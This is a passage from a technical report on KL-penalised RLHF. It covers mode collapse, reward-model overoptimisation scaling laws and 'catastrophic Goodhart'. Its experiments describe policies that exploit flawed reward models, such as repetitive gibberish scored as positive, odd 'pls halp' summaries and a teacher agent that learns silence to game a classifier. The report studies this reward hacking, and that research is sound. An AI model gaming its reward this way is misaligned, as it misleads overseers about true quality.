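The optimal policy gives a response a probability of exactly zero if and only if the original model does. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so every response remains possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, in which a model's output shrinks to a few kinds of response. The guarantee has little practical value, because a nonzero probability can still be negligible. At β = 0.1, the helpful response in the example has a probability of about 6 in 100 million.

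Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

A response that was originally $k$ times rarer than another therefore needs $\beta\ln k$ more reward to become equally likely. If it was a million times rarer, it needs 13.8 more points at β = 1 but only 1.4 at β = 0.1. Because the required reward grows only with the logarithm of $k$, a rare response whose reward is much too high can still dominate the optimal policy. When rewards are bounded, the penalty limits how much more likely any response can become. If rewards span 3 points and β is 1, the limit is about 20 times the response's original probability.

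Training may never sample the responses that the formula favours. A run of 256,000 responses, the number used for InstructGPT, would probably never include a type of response that the original model gives once in a million. The policy would then get no direct signal about that response's reward, whether the response was a good solution or exploited a mistake in the reward model. The formula can therefore overstate both the danger and the possible gain from very rare responses.

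### Does the direction of the KL divergence reduce variety?

The objective minimises the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Like the penalty itself, this divergence increases only a little when $\pi$ drops a response, whereas the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, increases a great deal. Researchers therefore describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, with the training data as its target.

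One explanation for the loss of variety is that RLHF penalizes reverse KL rather than forward KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in training with verifiable rewards to the standard reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes forward KL as ideal but intractable, so it uses an approximation within each group of sampled responses.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the variety of a policy's responses depends mainly on the original probabilities, the scale of the rewards and β. A policy that matches $\pi^*$ exactly has zero divergence from it in either direction, so it has the same variety. $\pi^*$ can be very narrow because the odds between two responses grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 points multiplies those odds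 by about 22,000.

Reversing the penalty itself also gives a different optimum, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) discusses. With $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ as the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\mu - r(x,y)}$$

where the constant $\mu$ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The fairest comparison is between policies with similar proxy rewards:

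| Penalty | Vague | Helpful | Invented | Expected proxy reward | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | 2.5 |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 2.02 | 2.5 |

The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which would be 3 if all three responses were equally likely. Changing the direction of the KL penalty changes which responses keep their probability but hardly affects the variety. This is consistent with what GX-Chen and colleagues warn, that a forward-KL penalty may not be mass-covering.

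Their other explanation concerns responses with equal rewards, which are common when a checker marks answers only as right or wrong. If two correct answers start with probabilities of 29% and 1%, the first stays 29 times as likely as the second for every β. A smaller penalty makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change this ratio.

Whether this is collapse depends on the definition. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines collapse as a substantial fall in the effective number of distinct correct solutions, compared with the initial policy. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the original model's mix of correct answers, so it does not collapse by that definition. Yet Dymetman notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that trained models sometimes solve fewer problems than the original when both get many attempts. With equal rewards, such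 a loss must come from a failure to reach the optimum.

Dymetman demonstrates one such failure with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the policy chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so it can't represent the original model's full mix of correct sequences. Its easiest way to be correct is to repeat one token. At β = 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this. At β = 0.1, the best policy found put 97% on one of them.

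The direction of the divergence matters here. Minimizing the forward KL from the original model's mix of correct sequences gives a much more varied policy from the same restricted family, but only 39% of its output is correct, barely above the original model's 35%. Collapse can also occur when the policy can represent the target. In a less restricted version, gradient ascent at small β still led to collapse, but starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the problem.

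Evidence from language models also suggests a trade-off. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL, and finds that moving towards forward KL preserves more diversity but loses some precision. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths and got better results with a reverse-KL penalty than with a forward one, probably because the forward penalty kept entropy too high.

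GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead, giving extra reward to good responses that the original model rarely produced, so that the optimal policy makes all good responses equally likely. For the two correct answers at 29% and 1%, the rarer one needs an extra $\beta\ln 29$, which is 3.4 points at β = 1 and only 0.0034 at β = 0.001. In their experiments with language models and models that design molecules, the method increased diversity without lowering quality, under either direction of KL. It relies on the reward to identify good responses, so in the three-response example it could make the invented answer even more likely.

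## Does staying close protect against a flawed reward model?

In the three-response example, the policy went wrong because the reward model overrated a response that the original model rarely gave. The KL penalty is a sensible safeguard if real reward models also make most of their serious mistakes on responses that the original model rarely gives. Researchers have tested this by letting policies move different distances from the original model and measuring the true reward at each distance.

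### Why errors should grow with distance

The reward model learned mainly from responses like the original model's, so its scores should become less reliable as the policy moves away from the original. The policy also moves towards whichever responses score highest, including those scored too high by mistake.

Not every mistake makes distance dangerous. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus random noise, with the same amount of noise everywhere. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

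$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true reward. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, the share is 80%. The proxy is then too optimistic, but the true reward never falls, so this kind of error gives no reason to stay close.

The true reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep adding text after it has stopped helping. They had seen policies do this in other experiments.

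Collecting more comparisons between the original model's responses might not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a reward model too simple to match people's preferences everywhere will match them best where it has the most data. Even unlimited comparisons would then produce the wrong reward model for a policy that has moved away from that data. In the paper's toy task, the policy picks a point on a plane and a very small network models the reward. The network ranked points well near the starting policy, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell.

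### Policies with a weak tie or none

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty to continue book excerpts. The reward was the confidence of a classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, that the text was positive. The policy continued every excerpt with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. With an entropy bonus, the policy wrote more varied gibberish.

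The classifier replaced human judges, and nobody had trained it to tell English from nonsense. This result shows that a narrow reward needs something else to keep the text sensible. It is weaker evidence of how soon a reward model trained on human comparisons will fail.

A coding error in the same project showed a limit of this protection. The error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. Staying close to the original model kept the text readable but could not correct a reward that was wrong everywhere.

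Stiennon and colleagues tested overoptimisation by training summarisation policies against one reward model at a range of β values and asking human labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. As optimisation became stronger, the labellers first liked the summaries more and then less. Eventually, higher reward model scores went with lower human ratings.

Three policies trained against that reward model ended further from the original as β decreased. The divergence was 3.8 nats at β = 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07, and 19 nats at 0.05, so halving β increased it fivefold. The paper also includes summaries from a badly overoptimized policy, about 250 nats from the original. These summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but in a bizarre style. One begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons", and many end with "pls halp".

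The pleas may come from a bias that the team found in a reward model of the same size, 1.3 billion parameters. They added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories. The reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher about two thirds of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only a quarter of the time.

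If the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the original model, the reward model should also be less accurate on the policy's own output. The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the supervised model, and on 62.3% of pairs from the final trained policy, which was 14 nats away. But the labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4% (standard error about 6 points). The trained policy's summaries were apparently harder for anyone to tell apart, so the reward model's lower agreement with labellers is only weak evidence that it had become worse.

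### Measuring the rise and fall

Mapping the whole curve with human raters would take an enormous number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

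"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the policy. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. The paper's main PPO runs had no KL penalty.

With both methods, the gold reward rose and later fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Simple formulas fitted the gold reward well, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and $a$ and $b$ as constants for each method and reward model:

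$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The formulas also show how much room there is for error. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. A PPO run can therefore go well past the best stopping point and still be better than no training. (The PPO formula probably fails very close to the original model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

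Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, then found that it still held at 10 nats. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. They had less success modelling the proxy reward.

Larger reward models were more robust. For PPO, the same value of $a$ fitted every size of reward model, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the models grew. In an invented example, if $a$ is 1, reducing $b$ from 0.4 to one third moves the peak from about 20 nats to 55 and raises its height from 1.8 to 2.5. A modest improvement in the reward model can make a much longer run worthwhile.

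More data also improved reward models of every size, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they did little better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

The more capable policy didn't exploit the reward model faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. However, the test covered only two sizes, and neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

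PPO moved much further from the original model than best-of-n, measured by KL divergence, to achieve the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, at equal proxy reward, human raters judged the two methods' summaries to be similar in quality even though the PPO policy was further from the original. Some of PPO's movement evidently had little to do with reward, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for another.

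The synthetic set-up probably understates the problem. The gold model and the proxies are all versions of GPT-3, so they may share mistakes, which the set-up would count as true reward. The gold model may also differ from what people want. Human ratings in the summarisation experiment also rose and then fell, but nobody has measured the shape of that curve in comparable detail.

### The penalty acted like early stopping

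If the KL penalty protects against a flawed reward model beyond limiting how far the policy moves, a run with the penalty should achieve more true reward than a run without it at the same distance from the original. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size. They found that the gold reward, their stand-in for true reward, depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much as stopping it earlier would have done.

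At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged, so the gap between them widened. This may be because the penalty discourages changes that increase divergence without raising the proxy reward. More of the policy's divergence would then come from changes that raise the proxy reward, including those that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

In this result, the true reward fell as the policy moved away from the original model, so staying close helped. But the penalty protected the policy no better than stopping at the right moment. It is still useful in practice because, when it is strong enough, the divergence levels off and the exact stopping time matters less. With either method, someone has to find a good distance by checking true quality, because the proxy reward doesn't show when the policy has moved too far.

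Gao and colleagues caution that the finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, so one set-up is not enough to dismiss the penalty. But the finding is consistent with what Hilton, one of the paper's authors, expected, which is that well-tuned PPO could control the change without a penalty.

PPO's clipping also affects the comparison. It makes the divergence from the original model grow much more slowly, so even the runs without a penalty were restrained to some degree. Their divergence still grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues do not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

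### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that direct alignment methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) also have this problem, even though they don't use a reward model to score new responses.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" reports experiments on Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. All three methods have a coefficient β that controls how closely the policy is held to the original model, and the experiments covered seven values of it. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. With every method, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further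 from the original model. Runs with a small β, which allows the policy to move further, often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse from there.

The PPO formula above fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that this exact formula is correct. Larger models were less prone to the decline, and the largest one trained with IPO showed little or none.

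Correcting for response length didn't remove the decline, so the models must have been exploiting something besides length. Like PPO, these methods learn from a limited set of comparisons, which provide little information about most of the responses a policy could give.

### How much distance can the comparisons support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy should move from the original model when its reward model is trained on $M$ comparisons. Let $K$ be the KL budget, the largest KL divergence allowed between the policy and the original model. They begin with a limit that applies to any policy, however good its reward model.

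Assume that the true rewards of the original model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and measure rewards from their average. As shown earlier, the reward minus the KL penalty can never exceed $\beta \log Z$. For normally distributed rewards, $\log Z$ is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. A policy that uses its full budget therefore satisfies

$$\text{gain} - \beta K \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{gain} \le \beta K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

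This holds for every positive β, including values that nobody used in training. The tightest limit comes from $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, which makes each term on the right equal to $\sigma\sqrt{K/2}$. Adding them gives

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations, and a budget of 8 nats allows at most 4. Doubling the possible gain takes four times the divergence. (The normal distribution matters here, because with heavier tails $Z$ can be infinite and the limit disappears.)

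The comparisons impose a second limit. In the model that Aouad and colleagues use, rewards of different responses are independent, so a response that appears in no comparison is average as far as anyone can tell. The best a policy can do is pick the best response among those that people have compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and only a fraction $p$ of these are suitable answers to any given prompt. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is, on average, no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean. Together, the two limits give

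$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget no longer raises the limit. If every compared response were relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), the figures would be:

| Comparisons | Largest useful budget | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 5.4σ |

The useful budget grows by only about 0.7 nats each time the number of comparisons doubles, because extra draws rarely beat the best one so far by much. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can achieve gains of this form by comparing every pair within a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. With 100,000 comparisons, the group has 447 responses and supports about 6 nats, half the figure in the table. The general form stays the same when the labels contain random errors.

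These figures are not settings for a PPO run. Stiennon and colleagues used about 65,000 comparisons, and their final policies ended 14 and 18 nats from the original. Even the generous formula gives only 11.8 nats for that many comparisons. The results don't contradict the formula, because some of the distance under PPO comes from changes that don't affect the reward. The independence assumption is also strong, since reward models are useful only if they can generalise from one response to another, an ability that the fraction $p$ represents only crudely.

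The theory explains why a larger budget stops helping, but not why it makes the policy worse. In the proof, the reward model gives each response its average true reward given the data, so unfamiliar responses get average scores. A policy trained on it would stop improving but wouldn't get worse. For performance to decline, the reward model must overrate some unfamiliar responses.

To test the effect of the amount of data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-n sampling with increasing n. They also reweighted the responses using the formula for the optimal policy, as an idealised version of training with a KL penalty. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that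 any amount of optimisation achieved.

With the smallest proxies, best-of-n and error-free labels, they fitted four possible relationships between this peak and the amount of data:

| Peak gold reward grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

Logarithmic growth clearly fits the results better than anything faster. In this setting, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fit almost equally well, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. When the team added noise that changed a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxies. With error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ had a small but statistically significant advantage for the larger proxies.

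The experiment involved no reinforcement learning or human labels, and the gold rewards weren't exactly normally distributed. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurred. They support the claim that data brings slowly diminishing gains, but they only indirectly support the advice to increase the budget with the logarithm of $M$.

### Refreshing the reward model

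If the reward model fails because the policy has moved away from its training data, developers can collect new comparisons where the policy is now. Gao and colleagues use their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a run covers the total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

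Using $k$ stages adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the gain. At the distance where the gain from a single reward model would peak, four stages would multiply that gain by about 2.4. This prediction depends on its assumptions and must fail for very large $k$. Refreshing the reward model does not reduce the steady noise described earlier, which affects $a$.

Ziegler and colleagues compared fresh labels with old ones at the same total of 60,000. One policy trained with a reward model that they kept updating on its latest summaries, while another used a reward model trained only on the original model's output. Labellers preferred the policy with updated rewards 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, according to the results table. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.)

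Continuous updating made the software complicated, and by the time the team identified a careless labeller, some of that person's judgments had already gone into the reward model. The resulting policies copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labellers preferred the Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases, possibly because checking for copied text was a quick way to judge accuracy. New comparisons can keep a reward model close to the labellers' judgments, but they also reinforce any mistakes in those judgments.

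The team recommended collecting labels in large batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues did so. They trained their final reward models on all the labels they had collected, including more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained against the previous reward model. The new data thus included some of the kinds of summaries on which the old reward model might have failed.

Ackermann and colleagues try to get a similar benefit without new labels. Their method repeats these steps:

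1. Train the policy with PPO against the current reward model.
2. Give each old comparison a weight equal to the probability of its two responses under the new policy, divided by their probability under the original model.
3. Retrain the reward model with these weights, so that it fits best where the policy is now.
4. Measure the KL penalty from the new policy instead of the original model, and continue.

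The experiments on Reddit summaries used a 1-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. Averaged over three runs, the policy's win rate against the reference summaries was 62.9% with ordinary PPO, 71.4% with two stages of the new method and 73.6% with three. The method also helped when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results.

A further experiment, with one run per version, suggests that most of the improvement came from moving the reference for the KL penalty:

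| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, penalty measured from the newer policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

If the reward model's scores are reliable only near the original model, moving the reference without correcting the reward model should be risky. Moving it helped here, perhaps because the original penalty was too strong. Tuning the penalty coefficient β also improved ordinary PPO, though not to the level of the full method.

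The reweighting was also very mild. Exact weights vary so much that a few comparisons can dominate, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair of responses that has become a million times as likely counts only about 1.4% more than before. A correction this small can do little of what the theory describes, and the experiments don't show how much retraining on old comparisons can achieve once a policy has moved far from them.

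## When can a model stay close and still go wrong?

A policy can go wrong while its KL divergence from the original model stays small, because the divergence is an average over everything the policy writes. A few responses or tokens can change drastically without raising the average much. The average also hardly rises when the policy stops giving some of the responses that the original model gave.

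### Rare responses with enormous scores

Suppose the original model gives a particular response one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10,000 when ordinary responses score about zero. If training raises its probability to one in a thousand, the mean reward goes up by about 10. The divergence from the original model is

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001} + 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.0069 - 0.0010 = 0.0059 \text{ nats}$$

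The response has become 1,000 times as likely, but the other 999 in every 1,000 responses are much the same, and they dominate the average. Even with β at 100, the penalty would take only 0.6 points off the gain. The true reward has hardly changed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can go as far as one likes if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed. That means the chance of a reward above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ as $t$ grows. Their proof picks a threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of all responses scoring above it to $c/t$. Those responses then contribute at least $c$ to the mean reward, at a cost of roughly

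$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(r > t)} \text{ nats}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so a higher threshold makes the same gain cheaper. For a gain of at least about 10 points:

| Threshold | New probability of a score above it | Cost if the original chance is $1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | Cost if it is $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
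| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

The same construction works for a gain of 1,000 points or any other size. Raising β doesn't help. With a heavy tail, the sum $Z$ in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

If the true reward is light-tailed, however, a small divergence from the original model can change it only slightly. So when the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model, a policy can have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and almost no gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

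The penalty works much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Write the proxy reward as $V + X$, the true reward plus an error. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\cdot e^{X/\beta}$$

If $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor favours errors that raise the score equally at every level of true quality. The policy then gains as much true reward as it would from an error-free reward model at the same β. The errors add some divergence without raising true reward, but do no other harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward has no upper bound, it then rises without limit as β falls.

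It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality, because independence is a stronger condition. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores every response exactly right except those within one standard deviation of average, whose scores are noisy. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses whose errors happen to raise their scores. However high a score the policy is trained to reach, its expected true quality never gets far past one standard deviation above average.

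### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for what a language model writes.

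Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also ran an automated search for text that Starling would score highly. The best sequence it found scored about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average, and the Llama model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by 0.026 points and diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats. If rewards were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the mean by up to 5.2 standard deviations. The sequence is nearly the opposite of the one-in-a-million example, since its score is modest and it is extremely unlikely.

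The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse cases. A light-tailed total also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Still, in the more recent *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also say that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

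But Gao and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall, and it shouldn't have fallen at all if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, for example because a response that exploits the reward model tends to be bad in other ways. (They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than open ones.) On this evidence, dependent errors are the more pressing problem in current RLHF, and heavy tails are a risk for future rewards from other sources.

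The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Training may not find them, because it may never sample the rare responses they depend on. Kwa and colleagues consider the failure more likely when training holds the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once most of the mean reward comes from a few huge scores, letting the other responses get worse barely lowers it. This frees up divergence that the policy can use to reach more extreme scores while staying at the target.

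### An original model that only predicts people

The original model, which this report has so far treated as a safe starting point, predicts what people would write, but it also gives some probability to things that people would never do.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simple case in which a policy stays close to a good predictor of people but not to the people themselves. Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, a model that predicts them gives it a probability of 1% because it can't rule the action out, and the trained policy copies the model exactly. The people's divergence from the model is 0.01 nats, so the model is a good predictor. The policy's divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes that action and they never do.

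Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that gives weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, halving the weight for each extra bit of program. Any hypothesis that fits the data has a variant that agrees with it in every situation so far but switches to some other behaviour in a new kind of situation. Both fit the data equally well, so the variant keeps its weight relative to the original, and that relative weight depends only on how many extra bits it takes to describe the switch.

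If the switch takes 30 bits, the variant has at least about a billionth of the original hypothesis's weight. A policy that follows the variant has a divergence of at most $30\ln 2$, or 21 nats, over its whole lifetime. The behaviour only has to be simple to describe, even if it resembles nothing that people have done. "Do whatever earns the most reward" has a short description even when carrying it out is complicated. A modest KL budget can therefore permit a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward, which is dangerous if the reward is flawed.

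More data on trusted people helps surprisingly little, because it rules out behaviours only in the kinds of situation it covers, and simple new situations keep arising. Cohen and colleagues prove that the safe budget grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem assumes an ideal predictor that no real program can implement and an agent capable enough to find a near-optimal plan. The agent must also encounter a situation that is new but simple to describe, in one continuous lifetime with no resets. The theorem matters in practice only if real language models, like the ideal predictor, tend to avoid assigning very low probabilities to simple behaviour.

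Cohen and colleagues tested that part on Mixtral-8x7B, a model without RLHF training. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and a small classifier rewarded the teacher from 0 to 1 for how positive the student sounded. Mixtral was also the original model against which the agent's KL divergence was measured. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it either became negligible once the agent found a good strategy or prevented learning. They therefore built a policy whose total divergence could not exceed a set limit in each 256-token conversation.

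With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the original Mixtral's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

A 10-nat budget is roughly enough to turn a kind of conversation that occurs once in 22,000 into the usual kind. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, Mixtral gave this simple behaviour a higher probability than it has in real conversations, and the agent exploited the difference.

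The experiment supports the claim that a policy can steer a language model into a simple pattern while diverging little from the original model. It doesn't test the claim about near-optimal plans, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The experiment is also small, with three runs at the larger budget and four at the smaller, one of which the team discarded because the agent had learned too little.

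### A base policy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor with a more cautious one. The new predictor keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. If three hypotheses assign an action 10%, 8% and 0%, the predictor gives it 0%. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person what to do.

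If the set contains the correct hypothesis, which the method can make very likely, the cautious policy is no more likely than the people themselves to take any given action. A policy's divergence from the people is then at most its divergence from the cautious policy, a guarantee that an ordinary predictor lacks. An action that people would never take has zero probability under the cautious policy, so no finite budget permits it.

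The agent asks for help less often as it learns. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large model. Several models trained separately might approximate the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic. Tying a policy to human behaviour could also limit how far it surpasses people.

### What an average over tokens hides

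The silent teacher used most of its allowed divergence from Mixtral in its first few replies. After several silent turns, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence, even though the change affected the whole conversation.

A large change in behavior can also produce a low average divergence per token within a single response. Suppose the original model answers a certain kind of question in French 0.1% of the time, and training makes the policy always answer in French. The choice of language adds $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence. After the first few words, the original model would also continue in French, so the remaining tokens add nothing. Over a 500-token answer, the average is 0.014 nats per token, about a twenty-fourth of the per-token figure in Ziegler and colleagues' 8-nat experiment.

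Longer responses lower the average divergence per token without reducing the overall change. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations but kept the total divergence budget fixed, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. They recommend watching the total divergence instead of the average per token. The total is still averaged over responses, though, so it can miss a severe change that affects few of them, as in the one-in-a-million example.

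### Abandoning good responses

A policy can also go wrong by producing a narrower range of responses, because RLHF's reverse-KL penalty is small when the policy drops some of them. If the original model has ten equally likely ways of solving a problem and the trained model keeps only one, the KL divergence is 2.3 nats, or about 0.002 nats per token over a 1,000-token solution.

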